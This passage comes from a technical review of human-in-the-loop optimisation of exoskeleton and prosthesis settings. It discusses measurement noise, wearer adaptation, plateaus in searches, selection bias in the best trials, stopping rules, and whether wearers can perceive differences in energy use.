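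Menn and colleagues compared these methods with global ones on artificial functions with up to 96 settings, and on two simulated walking robots whose controllers have 33 and 102 settings. The search budget was ten evaluations per setting. All the raters were simulated, with noise equal to 10% of the range of utilities.

Local search did best on functions with many settings and steep, narrow peaks. PrefSQP consistently beat GIPBO on the standard test functions, so the estimated curvature was useful despite its weak basis. TuRPBO reached the best final result on both robots. Global methods were competitive when there were few settings, and they often did better on very smooth functions, because a local search from a poor start could get stuck on a minor peak. The robot searches began with five random trials per setting, and the purely local methods were less reliable without them.

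Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, prove a guarantee with the same weakness. Their method estimates a direction of improvement by perturbing the current setting at random and asking for a comparison. With suitable perturbation and step sizes, it converges to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but this can be a minor peak. A person who compares settings around a minor peak will find nothing better nearby, however many comparisons they make, and the plateau will look as though no further improvement is possible.

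Even the budgets in these tests would be hard on a human rater. Ten evaluations for each of 102 settings make 1,020 evaluations. At two minutes of walking each, they would take 34 hours, not counting the random trials at the start. Menn and colleagues say their methods still need testing on real systems with human feedback, where answers may be less consistent and some differences too small to notice.

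## Ankle exoskeletons tuned by energy cost

Researchers have run searches of this kind on living people for more than a decade. In studies of ankle exoskeletons, the feedback is usually the energy the wearer uses while walking, not a stated preference. An energy measurement shows the size of a difference, unlike a comparison, but each measurement takes minutes of walking. The result also changes as the wearer gets used to the device, and one experiment ran long enough to measure this change.

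### Measuring effort from breath

The wearer breathes through a mask attached to a sensor, which measures how much oxygen the body takes up and how much carbon dioxide it gives off. A standard equation converts these amounts into a rate of energy use, called the metabolic cost, usually in watts per kilogram of body weight. Researchers subtract the rate for standing still to get the metabolic cost of walking itself.

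Breath measurements of energy use vary a lot from one breath to the next. Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*, say a usable average needs at least one to two minutes of breathing. The measurements also lag behind the muscles' energy use, because cells adjust their energy production slowly and the gases take time to travel through the body. Because of this variation and lag, a conventional measurement takes four to six minutes of walking per setting.

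Software can shorten this by modelling the lag. In Kim and colleagues' model, the reading approaches its new level exponentially, with a time constant of 42 seconds. Suppose a better setting lowers the true cost from 3.0 to 2.0 watts per kilogram. After t seconds, the reading is

2.0 + e^(−t/42)

It is still 2.49 after 30 seconds and falls to 2.06 by two minutes. The software fits this curve to the breath measurements from a short trial and estimates where it will level off.

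### Four torque settings and an evolutionary search

Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017) relied on such estimates in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*. Their exoskeleton applies a torque, or turning force, that helps the ankle push off at the end of each step. Four parameters define the torque: its peak strength, when in the stride it peaks, how long it takes to rise and how long it takes to fall.

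*Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (2022) describes how CMA-ES tuned the four parameters. Each generation has eight settings, based on the rule of thumb 4 + 3 ln(n), rounded down, where n is the number of parameters. The wearer walks for two minutes with each setting, and CMA-ES ranks the eight by metabolic cost. The optimiser therefore updates its distribution once every 16 minutes of walking.

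The tuned settings cut metabolic cost by an average of 24.2% compared with wearing the device with its torque off. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (Martin and Collins, 2026) reports that the largest earlier reduction was 14%. The comparison with zero torque shows that the tuned device helped, but not how much of the help came from tuning, since an untuned setting might have saved nearly as much energy after the same amount of practice.

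Zhang, Fiers and colleagues' two-minute estimates were off by about 4% on average. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the settings, so these errors matter more when the settings are close in energy use. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4%, two settings whose true energy use differs by 10% would be ranked correctly 96% of the time. For a 2% difference, that drops to 64%.

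### Bayesian optimisation on step frequency

Kim and colleagues tested whether Bayesian optimisation needed less walking than gradient descent, an established method that repeatedly moves a setting in the direction that lowers energy use. To avoid hardware complications, they tuned the step frequency of people who wore no device. A metronome set the rhythm while the treadmill ran at a constant speed. They recruited nine people and excluded one whose gradient-descent search diverged.

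Each iteration of gradient descent took about three minutes, during which the person walked at 5% below and 5% above the current frequency. Bayesian optimisation tried one frequency at a time, for about two minutes, and chose the next by expected improvement. On a separate day, each person walked for six minutes at each of nine frequencies so the researchers could estimate the true optimum.

Bayesian optimisation was faster, settling after about five iterations (10 minutes), compared with about seven (21 minutes) for gradient descent. The frequencies it settled on were 5.5% away from the optimum, compared with 8.1% for gradient descent, but this difference was not statistically significant.

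These times depend on how settling is defined. By the criterion based on step frequency, Bayesian optimisation counted as settled once the frequency changed by less than 1% between iterations. Gradient descent had to meet a stricter limit of 0.41%, because with a 1% limit it stopped after 12 minutes in simulation, when it was still 12% away from the optimum on average.

Kim and colleagues' participants had been walking all their lives, so their first and last measurements were reasonably comparable. That would not be true of someone getting used to a new device, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation because their method gives old and new trials equal weight. They tried giving recent trials more weight, but the search then returned to settings it had already explored and took longer. They suggest, among other things, training people before the search begins. *Using Dynamic Bayesian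 Optimization to Induce Desired Effects* (2024) simulates another option, a form of Bayesian optimisation meant for people who are still learning.

### How noise alone flattens a search

Martin and Collins simulated tuning an ankle exoskeleton for a wearer who never learns or tires. They used a formula for metabolic cost that approximates Zhang, Fiers and colleagues' measurements, and based the noise on 88 trials from the same study. The standard deviation of the error was 34.2% for a half-minute trial and 0.4% for a 5.5-minute trial. They added 3% to both because even a long trial misses slower changes in the body. They also used three artificial cost functions, and ran 100 CMA-ES searches on each of the four functions.

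With short trials, the cost dropped quickly and then levelled off far from the optimum. With longer trials, it dropped more slowly but ended closer to the optimum. In every case, CMA-ES ranked the settings less accurately as it approached the optimum. The simulated wearer doesn't change and the plateau's level depends on trial length, so noise must cause much of the shortfall. On the ankle function, the best fixed trial length, judged by speed, reliability and the wearer's total effort, was four minutes, twice the usual length in experiments.

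Martin and Collins's method varies the length of the trials. It estimates how much each setting's cost will differ from its nearest neighbour's by multiplying the distance between the two settings by the local slope of the cost. It then makes the trial just long enough that this difference is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the measured difference, which gives about a 90% chance of ranking the pair correctly. Trials are short at first, when the settings are far apart, and mostly get longer as the search converges. The method came within 5% of the lowest possible cost, and stayed there, in 393 of 400 searches. It took 24% to 65% less time than CMA-ES with the best fixed trial length.

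Longer trials can't remove the 3% noise that Martin and Collins added. Even with the longest trial, two settings that differ by 2% are ranked correctly only about two times in three. Any search that relies on single measurements of this kind will therefore miss some of the last few percent of possible improvement.

Bayesian optimisation did better still on the simulated ankle, needing 71% less time than the adaptive method to come within 5%. It was much less reliable on a function with many minor valleys, coming within 5% in only 42% of searches even at its best trial length. Martin and Collins report a similar pattern in an earlier simulation study, *Simulating human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance to compare optimization algorithm performance* (Kutulakos and Slade, 2024), where CMA-ES did relatively better as the cost function became more complex. The ankle simulation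 may overstate how well Bayesian optimisation works, because the simulation's formula treats the four parameters as independent. On a real ankle, a torque that peaks late in the step has little time to fall before the foot leaves the ground, so peak time and fall time affect each other.

### Fifteen novices over five days

A real wearer does learn. *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance* (Poggensee and Collins, 2021) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of that learning from those of the tuning. Fifteen people who had never worn an exoskeleton completed the study, walking on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second with a motorised exoskeleton on each ankle.

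The generic setting, used for comparison, was the average of the settings an earlier search had found for ten other people. On the first day, every participant walked with it in two six-minute trials. They also walked with the torque off and in ordinary shoes.

Five training days followed, each with 72 minutes of walking in the exoskeleton. The researchers had randomly assigned the participants to three groups of five:

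- The static group walked with the generic setting throughout. A sound played every two minutes, as it did when the setting changed in the other groups, so these participants did not know that nothing was changing.
- The continued-optimisation group went through four generations of CMA-ES a day. A generation had nine two-minute trials: the generic setting, seven new candidates, and the optimiser's current best estimate. Each day's search carried on from the previous day's result, so the candidates varied widely at first and less later on.
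- The re-optimisation group followed the same routine, but its search went back to the original starting point every morning. The settings therefore varied widely all week.

After training each day, the researchers measured the results in separate six-minute trials, using only the last three minutes of each. Participants walked with every setting twice, first in a random order and then in reverse. With four settings, the one tested first is also tested eighth, and the one tested second is also tested seventh, so every setting has an average position of 4.5. Tiredness that builds steadily over the session therefore affects every setting equally.

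On the first day, the generic setting reduced metabolic cost by an average of 10% compared with zero torque. The table shows the savings at the end of the experiment, also compared with zero torque, and how long each group took to get used to the generic setting.

| Group | Saving with generic setting | Saving with customised setting | Minutes to adapt to generic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 28% | not tested | 218 |
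| Continued optimisation | 31% | 39% | 131 |
| Re-optimisation | 18% | 12% | 81 |

Of the final 39% saving in the continued-optimisation group, 10 percentage points were present on the first day, about 21 came with training, and about 8 came from replacing the generic setting with a customised one. Poggensee and Collins summarise this as half from training and a quarter from customisation. The training share may be too low, because participants also needed about 27 minutes to get used to the exoskeleton with its torque off. This probably made that condition look more tiring on the first day and the initial saving look larger.

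The division is only approximate, because the first-day figure is an average over all 15 participants and the later figures come from five. The customised settings also used more torque than the generic one. Novices often can't tolerate high torque, so some of the benefit credited to customisation was available only to people with training.

The customised settings also may not have been very personal. On average, their torque peaked at 0.68 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight, compared with 0.54 for the generic setting, and slightly later in the stride. The time of the peak varied by less than 2% of the stride between participants. A new generic setting, averaged over fully trained people, might capture much of the remaining advantage. Poggensee and Collins did not test one, and acknowledge that they did not measure how sensitive the savings were to small changes around the generic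 setting.

Martin and Collins later used their adaptive method to tune an ankle exoskeleton for one 26-year-old man and measured an energy saving of 42%, close to the 39% they expected from the earlier experiment. However, one participant is too few to tell whether adaptive trials improve the result.

### A learning curve that looks like tuning

To track adaptation, all three groups retested the generic setting, at least 32 times per person. Poggensee and Collins fitted the measurements with an exponential curve:

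cost = a + a₀e^(−ωt)

Here t is the time spent walking with assistance, a is the floor that the energy cost approaches, a₀ is how far above that floor the cost starts, and ω sets how fast this excess shrinks. They counted a wearer as expert once the curve was within 5% of its floor. Over all participants, this took 109 minutes.

Suppose energy use starts at 2.8 watts per kilogram and the minimum is 2.0. To come within 5% of that minimum, the excess must fall from 0.8 to 0.1, which means halving three times. If this takes 109 minutes, each halving takes about 36. The first 36 minutes save 0.4 watts per kilogram, the next 36 save 0.2 and the last 36 save 0.1.

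Returns diminished even without tuning. In the static group, metabolic cost fell steeply and then levelled off, although nobody adjusted anything. If the continued-optimisation group had tried only new settings, its energy savings would have risen from about 10% to 39%, and readers could easily have credited the optimiser with the whole gain. The repeated generic trials showed that most of it came from practice.

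Reaching the floor sooner does not mean that the floor is better or that the wearer learned faster. In the example, a wearer who started at 2.4 instead of 2.8 would need only two halvings, or about 73 minutes, despite learning no faster. The re-optimisation group levelled off first, at 81 minutes, but gained the least. Some of its members improved early and then returned to where they had started.

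Poggensee and Collins suggest that varying the settings encourages people to try different ways of walking, as long as most of the settings are helpful. This would explain why the continued-optimisation group, which had wide variation followed by practice near the best settings, learned faster than the static group. The two groups ended with nearly the same metabolic cost for the generic setting, 2.27 and 2.25 watts per kilogram, so variation seems to have affected how fast people learned but not how much. Members of the re-optimisation group kept encountering unhelpful settings, and may have adopted one cautious gait that worked passably with all of them. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

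If it is right, too much variety in the settings may keep a wearer from ever learning to use the exoskeleton, even though an optimiser needs varied settings to find the best one. The measured energy costs would then level off at a poor result, and further exploration would only make the problem worse.

### Three speeds of change

In the continued-optimisation group, some exoskeleton parameters settled much faster than others. The peak time came within 5% of its predicted final value after two generations, or 36 minutes, and the rise and fall times took less than one generation. Participants in this group took 131 minutes to learn to use the generic setting. The peak torque was still rising when the experiment ended after 20 generations. According to the fitted curve, it would settle after 106 generations, or about 32 hours of walking, at 1.02 newton-metres per kilogram, compared with the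 0.68 that participants had reached.

The estimate of 106 generations comes from extending a curve to more than five times the length of the data. When Poggensee and Collins refitted the curve to resampled data, the middle half of the estimates ran from 28 to 108 generations. The evidence that torque had not settled is much stronger than the evidence about when it would settle.

The timing may have settled early for more than one reason. *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction* (2022), a study of running with ankle exoskeletons, tuned the timing at several fixed levels of torque. The time of the peak shifted by an average of only 0.7% of stance (the part of a stride when the foot is on the ground) between the first and last sessions, so timing appears to settle quickly in running too. But in Poggensee and Collins's experiment, the peak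 time ended close to the latest value the software allowed. Poggensee and Collins had chosen that limit for comfort, and a wider range might have allowed better timing.

Rise time settled quickly on average but differed considerably between participants. People may need different rise times, or rise time may hardly affect metabolic cost, so that the search could settle on different values with similar results. The running experiment favours the second explanation, because the start of the torque drifted by up to 9% of stance between sessions and further analysis suggested that this timing had little effect on metabolic cost. Tuning such a parameter further would bring almost no benefit.

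The slow rise in torque probably reflects changes in the wearers. Many participants disliked the assistance at first and found the generic setting too strong, but had grown comfortable with it by the end. Poggensee and Collins suggest that muscles at other joints may have strengthened, and that people's perception of the torque may have changed. They can't rule out that the optimiser was slow to find the right torque, and propose testing this by repeating the search with people who are already fully trained.

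### What a flat line can hide

The generic setting shows how a search can seem finished too early. It came from ten participants who had one day to get used to the exoskeleton and one day of optimisation, and its average peak torque was 0.54. After five days of training, a different group was using a peak torque of 0.68, which was still rising. The lower value may have been close to the best for people with two days of experience, but people could learn to use a better one.

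A wearer can also settle into a gait that no small change would improve, even though a quite different way of walking would take less energy. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (2024), which analyses the ten members of the static and continued-optimisation groups, warns that earlier experiments may have recorded a locally optimal gait of this kind. Further adjustments to the exoskeleton might not help such a wearer, even with a perfect optimiser and no noise.

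The metabolic cost of the customised settings came within 5% of its predicted minimum after 330 minutes. Poggensee and Collins doubt that person and exoskeleton had finished adapting to each other by then. The CMA-ES optimiser was sampling from a narrow range, so the settings changed little from day to day, which alone would have made metabolic cost look stable. Torque was still rising, so the plateau is weak evidence that no improvement was left.

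There are some signs that further torque would bring smaller additional savings. With the generic setting, the exoskeleton supplied 0.11 watts of mechanical power per kilogram and wearers saved 0.95 watts of metabolic energy per kilogram. With the customised settings, the power roughly doubled to 0.23, but the saving rose only to 1.21. The pattern was the same in the biomechanical analysis of the ankle joint. Compared with walking with the exoskeleton's torque off, the torque from the wearer's own muscles was 28% lower with the generic setting and 31% lower with the customised ones. The settings differed in timing as well as strength, so neither comparison isolates the effect of torque. Muscles at other joints also worked harder when the assistance was strong, which might lead to overuse injuries that would not show up in a measure of total energy.

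The ankle results therefore involve all four causes of a plateau. Noise limits how finely an optimiser can rank settings, the allowed range may have kept peak time from moving further, and adjusting rise time seems to leave little room for improvement. Adaptation had the largest influence on the overall saving, and it also has the most direct evidence, because the researchers kept retesting a setting that never changed.

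It is uncertain how far this applies to other people. Each group had only five members, enough to detect large effects of training but not to measure them precisely. Energy savings with the customised settings ranged from 25% to 59%. The participants were all healthy, with an average age of 24. Customisation could matter more for people whose gait has changed after a stroke or an amputation. For similar, healthy users, Poggensee and Collins question whether the extra saving justifies the effort. The search also began from a different setting than the generic one, which may have contributed to the difference between the two results.

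Training times will also differ. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (2024), people aged 65 or older had four hours of combined training and optimisation before the final measurements. That is more than twice the 109 minutes that young novices needed for a fixed setting, but less than the 330 minutes that customised settings took to level off. Poggensee and Collins expect devices at joints closer to the trunk, such as the hip, to be easier to master, and devices that assist several joints to take longer.

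Long experiments are the most reliable way to tell whether a wearer is trained or still improving, but few people can complete them. Poggensee and Collins needed about 29 laboratory hours per participant to obtain nine hours of walking. *Exo-Plore* (2026) points out that people with impaired mobility, who might benefit most, can rarely take part in such experiments, and proposes tuning hip exoskeletons on a simulated person who adapts to the assistance. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, a survey from November 2026, still lists finding good settings with limited human interaction as an open challenge.

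## Stair climbing and gait training: when settings and benefits settle separately

In the ankle training study, peak torque was still rising when the energy savings had almost levelled off, so the settings and the benefit of a search can settle at different times. Two experiments show opposite forms of this mismatch. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance During Stair Climbing* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025), the benefit settled while most settings were still changing. In *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), the settings appeared to settle but brought no measurable benefit.

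| | Stair climbing | Gait training |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 6, all new to wearable robots |
| Settings | Timing, duration and strength of hip assistance | Stiffness at the hip and knee of one leg |
| Outcome to reduce | Metabolic cost | Weighted sum of robot effort, tracking error and stiffness |
| Optimiser | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES |
| Length of search | 20 iterations | 70 one-minute trials over two days |
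| Did the settings settle? | Mostly not within 20 iterations | Apparently, more clearly for four people than for two |
| Tuned setting against a generic one, on fresh trials | 5.02% lower cost | No significant difference |

### Stair climbing: a better pattern for everyone

The hip exoskeleton helps raise the leg to the next step (flexion) and then straighten the hip (extension). The generic setting was based on the torque the hip's own muscles produce. After the search, Park and colleagues compared each person's tuned setting with the generic one in a separate validation. The tuned settings lowered metabolic cost by 5.02% compared with the generic setting, 11.44% compared with assistance switched off, and 4.5% compared with no exoskeleton. These figures imply that the generic setting did little more than offset the burden of wearing the device.

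Most of the improvement may have come from a change that suited everyone. Peak flexion torque moved from 65% of the stride to an average of 76.4%, with a spread of 3.7 percentage points between people. If that spread is a standard deviation, the shared shift was about three times as large. Flexion also shortened from 40% to 29.2% of the stride, and peak extension moved later, from 20% to 26.7%. Park and colleagues afterwards searched their data for the best single setting for all ten people and found it consistent with the individual optima. They did not test that setting in the validation, so we don't know how much of the 5.02% improvement it would have delivered.

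Metabolic cost met the convergence criterion after 18 iterations on average, while most of the settings had not met theirs by iteration 20. A flat region around the optimum would explain this. As in the earlier single-dial example, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. Suppose that moving peak flexion 10 points away from its best time raises metabolic cost by 5%. Moving it 3 points away then raises the cost by only

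(3/10)² × 5% = 0.45%

The search could move within a six-point range while energy use stayed within half a percent of its minimum, a difference too small to detect with a few minutes of breath measurement. The start of the torque behaved this way in the running experiment mentioned earlier, *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*.

Researchers can also read scattered settings as evidence that people need different assistance. In *Reducing the energy cost of walking with low assistance levels*, eight men wore a soft, clothing-like exosuit that assisted their hips. No two converged to the same force profile, and the best peak force ranged from 67 to 127 newtons. The researchers took this as confirmation that individual tuning matters, but noisy searches over a flat region would also end in different places. Testing each person with their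 own optimum and several other people's, on fresh trials, would help distinguish the two explanations. If all the settings work equally well, the region is flat, but if people do best with their own, they need different assistance.

The evidence for flatness on the stairs is suggestive at best. The order in which cost and settings settle depends on how strict each criterion is, so a lenient threshold for cost could make it settle first. Settling took an average of 18 of the 20 iterations, which left little time to see whether the cost would stay level. Practice may also have lowered the cost during the search. Bayesian optimisation deliberately tries settings whose effects are uncertain, so the tested settings can keep changing after the estimate of the best one has stopped.

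### Gait training: settled settings, no benefit

Gait training uses a robot to help people practise a walking pattern, usually in rehabilitation. Christou and colleagues recruited healthy people, who walked on a treadmill at their own pace while a screen compared their joint angles with a target path. The exoskeleton acted much like a spring. It applied no corrective torque while the leg stayed within a narrow band around the path, and pulled the leg back when it strayed outside. The optimiser tuned the stiffness of this spring at the hip and knee to minimise

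3 × robot effort + 1 × tracking error + 0.1 × stiffness

with each term scaled by its expected maximum. A good setting therefore keeps the person near the path with as little help as possible.

The stiffness changed every minute, and the researchers discarded the first 15 seconds of each trial. Each generation consisted of seven trials followed by a five-minute break, and participants completed five generations a day. At the end of each day, they walked for three minutes with each of several controllers, in three rounds and in random order. These included one with a generic stiffness of 200 newton-metres per radian, one with the stiffness from the best single trial of the search, and one with the average CMA-ES had reached.

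For four participants, that average moved smoothly from one generation to the next and the optimiser sampled from a steadily narrower range. These patterns were weaker in the other two. Christou and colleagues judged convergence from these paths, without a numerical threshold. Each person ended with a different combination, although most had a stiffer knee than hip.

In the fresh trials, neither tuned controller differed significantly from the generic one. Scores improved significantly from the first day to the second with all three controllers, including the unchanged generic one, which suggests that the gains came from practice.

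### What could have hidden a benefit

Christou and colleagues emphasise how much people's performance varied from trial to trial and as they learned or tired. They also point to co-adaptation, in which the person and the robot keep adjusting to each other. A participant might use a stiffer joint to walk more comfortably instead of following the path more closely, and the score would reflect that choice as well as the stiffness. Slade and colleagues warn that the process can converge to a poor result, oscillate or diverge if the person and the optimiser pursue different goals and respond at similar speeds.

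Little room for improvement would also fit the results. Christou and colleagues note that controllers based on fixed rules tend to work over a range of settings. The objective also gives a reason to expect this, because a person who learns to stay within the band needs almost no correction at any stiffness, so the settings differ only in the small stiffness penalty. However, simulations in *Model-based optimisation for the personalisation of robot-assisted gait training* (2025) predicted that personalising stiffness would improve a similar objective by about 30%. The simulations relied on a model of each person, and real people may respond to the stiffness in ways the model leaves out.

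The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Suppose tuning improves scores by 5% on average, and the measured improvement varies between people with a standard deviation of 8%. A paired comparison with six people would detect this only about one time in four, and an 80% chance of detection would require about 22 people. The correction for multiple comparisons that Christou and colleagues applied lowers the chance further. Still, the same six people were enough to detect the improvement between days, so any benefit from tuning was probably smaller or less consistent than the benefit from practice.

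Noise, co-adaptation, little headroom and low statistical power all remain possible explanations, and comparing only the tuned and generic settings cannot distinguish them. Including deliberately poor settings in the validation would help. If a very soft and a very stiff exoskeleton scored about the same as the generic one, stiffness would hardly matter for this task. If they scored much worse, that would show that the measurements can detect large effects and that the tuned and generic settings are both reasonably good.

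Researchers can check this sensitivity before a search begins. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, Ding, Kim and colleagues ran pilot tests with different pairs of timing parameters. The estimated effect on metabolic cost was 8.8 times the noise when they varied the times at which assistance peaked and ended, but only 1.1 times when they varied the times at which it started and peaked. They chose the peak and end times for the main experiment.

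Longer trials do not always improve the result of a search. Welker, Voloshina and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, tuned a motorised prosthesis for five people who had each lost a leg below the knee. They ran eight searches to reduce metabolic cost, using several kinds of controller. In fresh trials, metabolic cost was 1.2% to 3.5% lower with the tuned setting than with the generic one in three cases, and 0.5% to 9.1% higher in the other five. One participant walked for ten minutes with each setting instead of the usual two, for a total of 320 minutes, and the tuned setting still led to a metabolic cost 7.2% higher than the generic one. Short trials are therefore an unlikely explanation for this participant's result, though one person's result is little evidence about the others. Welker and colleagues suspect the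 cause lies in differences in how people with amputations learn, adapt or choose what to optimise as they walk.

### Why the best trial looks too good

All of these comparisons with a generic setting used fresh trials. Without fresh trials, a search would appear to find an improvement even if every setting were equally good. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4%, similar to that of two-minute estimates in the ankle experiments. On average, the best of the 20 readings will be 1.87 standard deviations better than the true value, an apparent gain of 7.5%, but the expected gain when the person tries that setting again is zero.

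Slade and colleagues say that a common misstep is picking out the best results after a search and reporting them as its benefit. This also affects the shape of the learning curve, because researchers often plot the best result so far.

| Trials so far | Best reading, in standard deviations better than average | Apparent gain with 4% noise | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2% | 0% |
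| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 8.6% | 0% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 9.7% | 0% |

The first five trials appear to bring a gain of 4.7%, and the last 40 add only 1.1%. A graph would show rapid progress followed by a plateau, even though no setting was better than any other.

When settings really do differ, the best reading is partly skill and partly luck. If their true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation n, the share of the apparent gain that is real averages

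s² / (s² + n²)

With s and n both at 4%, the best of 20 readings looks 10.6% better than the average setting. Only half of that gain is real, but a fresh trial of the chosen setting would still show a gain of about 5.3%.

In the gait-training experiment, the "optimised" stiffness by the end of the second day was the one with the best of 70 scores. If all the settings were equally good, the best score would be about 2.4 standard deviations better than average through luck alone. A mediocre stiffness tried late, when the person was more skilled from practice, could also beat a good one tried early. Luck and practice may explain why the best single trial led to no benefit, but not why the final CMA-ES average did no better, since that average combines many trials.

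A surrogate model can reduce the effect of luck by pooling information from neighbouring settings. Ding and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation and reported an average metabolic rate of 3.60 watts per kilogram for the optimal settings and 3.61 in the validation, so selection bias seems to have been small on average. The averages exclude an eighth participant, whose metabolic rate rose from 4.46 to 5.30. This person's rate without the suit also rose, from 4.32 at the start to 5.38 at the end, and Ding and colleagues attributed the change to fatigue. Without that comparison, new trials of the tuned setting would have made it look much worse than it was.

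In the stair-climbing study, fresh validation trials at the end measured the 5.02% improvement, but the figure of 18 iterations comes from the search. Trials run only at the end can confirm a gain but can't show when it stopped growing. Confirming the plateau would require fresh trials at several points, for example after 10, 15 and 20 iterations, with the generic setting repeated each time to correct for practice.

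### When to stop

Most searches end after a preset time, sometimes one chosen in pilot tests. Slade and colleagues object that people adapt at different speeds and that noise makes the optimiser's convergence time unpredictable. The strict stopping criteria used in computer simulations usually require more trials than a person can complete. Slade and colleagues want a stopping rule that is practical and tied to something meaningful.

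Some researchers end the search when the settings stop changing. In *Muscle coordination and recruitment during squat assistance using a robotic ankle–foot exoskeleton*, each search ended once the stiffness settings had converged three times in a row, which took about 16 minutes. In the running experiment, a search counted as converged when the CMA-ES step size, which controls how widely the optimiser samples, had fallen to half its initial value. In stair climbing, a rule based on settings could have prolonged the search after the benefit had levelled off, and in gait training it could have indicated success when there was no benefit. Settings also stop changing when they reach a limit. Three of the seven people in Ding and colleagues' analysis ended with the same pair of timings, apparently the latest that the software allowed.

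Ding and colleagues counted a search as converged when the surrogate's internal parameters had stopped changing much and its predicted maximum energy saving was changing by less than 4%. Searches took an average of 21.4 minutes to converge. The 4% threshold keeps the search short, but it could miss smaller, continuing improvements.

Wilson's *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* proposes stopping the search when the surrogate gives at least a chosen probability that some setting is within a chosen distance of the best possible result. For an exoskeleton, this might mean a 95% probability that the metabolic cost is within 1% of its minimum. A flat region doesn't prevent the search from stopping, because any setting within it is good enough. But the probability is only as reliable as the surrogate, and a surrogate that assumes a person's responses are stable may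 give a high probability to a setting that isn't good enough if the person is still learning.

*Simulating human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance to compare optimization algorithm performance* offers a way to choose a stopping rule before an experiment by testing it on simulated wearers, including a novice who adapts to the device. Real experiments often leave novices little time to adapt. In *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (2026), three participants, two of them new to the device, completed the search and the validation in a single session of three to four hours. Even a well-validated plateau from such a session may apply only to people with similar experience.

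## Exoskeletons tuned by what the wearer prefers

Measuring energy use from breath takes minutes per setting and captures only part of the experience of wearing an exoskeleton, so some researchers ask wearers which settings they prefer. A person choosing between two settings can weigh effort against comfort, balance and stability. Engineers would otherwise have to combine these factors into a single score, and Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues point out in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026) that nobody knows how to weight them. Preference also matters commercially, because people won't wear exoskeletons they don't enjoy, however much the devices help, as the engineer Kim Ingraham says in the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022).

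Many of these studies use pairwise comparisons. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019) uses them because walking in a lower-body exoskeleton is so unfamiliar that people can compare two gaits more easily and reliably than they can score one. A comparison can take less than a minute, but it helps guide the search only if the wearer can feel the difference between the two options.

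### What the wearer can feel

*Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) measured how well people sense their own energy use. Ten people walked in ankle exoskeletons whose assistance changed at random every two minutes, while a mask recorded their breathing. After each change, they gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to show whether they were exerting themselves more than before. Each person gave about 100 answers over three or four days.

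The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers and used it to find the just-noticeable difference, the change in energy use that the person judges correctly 75% of the time. This threshold averaged 22.7%. Over the previous decade, exoskeletons had reduced energy use by an average of only 9.6%. A wearer with the average threshold would judge a change of that size correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

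The same curve gives the chance of a correct judgement for any other difference of x percent:

P = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + e^(−0.0509x))

The 0.02 allows for occasional lapses of attention. The table applies the formula to differences from the experiments in earlier sections and shows how many comparisons are needed to detect each one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

| Difference in energy use | Example | Chance of a correct judgement | Comparisons needed |
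|---|---|---|---|
| 24.2% | Tuned ankle setting against zero torque | 76% | 30 |
| 11.6% | Customised against generic ankle setting, after five days of training | 64% | 100 |
| 5% | Tuned against generic hip setting on stairs | 56% | 530 |
| 2% | A late refinement | 52% | 3,300 |

The 11.6% is calculated from the ankle training study, where the customised setting saved 39% of the energy and the generic one saved 31%, so the customised setting used 61/69 as much energy as the generic one.

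Only the largest difference in the table reaches the average threshold. At two minutes per comparison, detecting the 5% gain from tuning on stairs would take nearly 18 hours. A search guided only by felt exertion would therefore level off because of noise, while breath measurements could still detect further savings.

People differ widely in this ability, with estimated thresholds ranging from 6.4% to 69.9%. Three of the ten people had thresholds below 9.6%. The most sensitive person would judge a 5% difference correctly about 70% of the time, so about 50 comparisons would be enough. The least sensitive person may have felt almost nothing, since their estimate is almost exactly the 70% upper limit that Medrano and colleagues had set in advance.

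The individual figures are rough, because studies of perception usually collect about 300 answers per person, more than this study did. Medrano and colleagues also can't be sure that people were judging exertion. If some were responding to the push of the motor, the true threshold for energy use would be even higher. Errors in the breath measurements weaken the apparent link between people's answers and their energy use, which makes the threshold look higher than it is.

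The threshold applies to conscious judgements of effort. Other experiments have found that people adjust their gait to save as little as 5% of their energy, apparently without noticing. A wearer may also clearly feel a badly timed push that makes little difference to energy use. The result therefore limits how well preferences can replace energy measurements, but a wearer may still be good at finding a comfortable setting.

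### How steady a preference is

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let people search for their preferred settings themselves. Twelve novices and 12 people already familiar with exoskeletons walked with a motorised brace on each ankle and a touchscreen showing a blank grid. They adjusted the assistance by touching points on the grid. One axis controlled its strength and the other its timing, but nobody told the participants what the axes meant.

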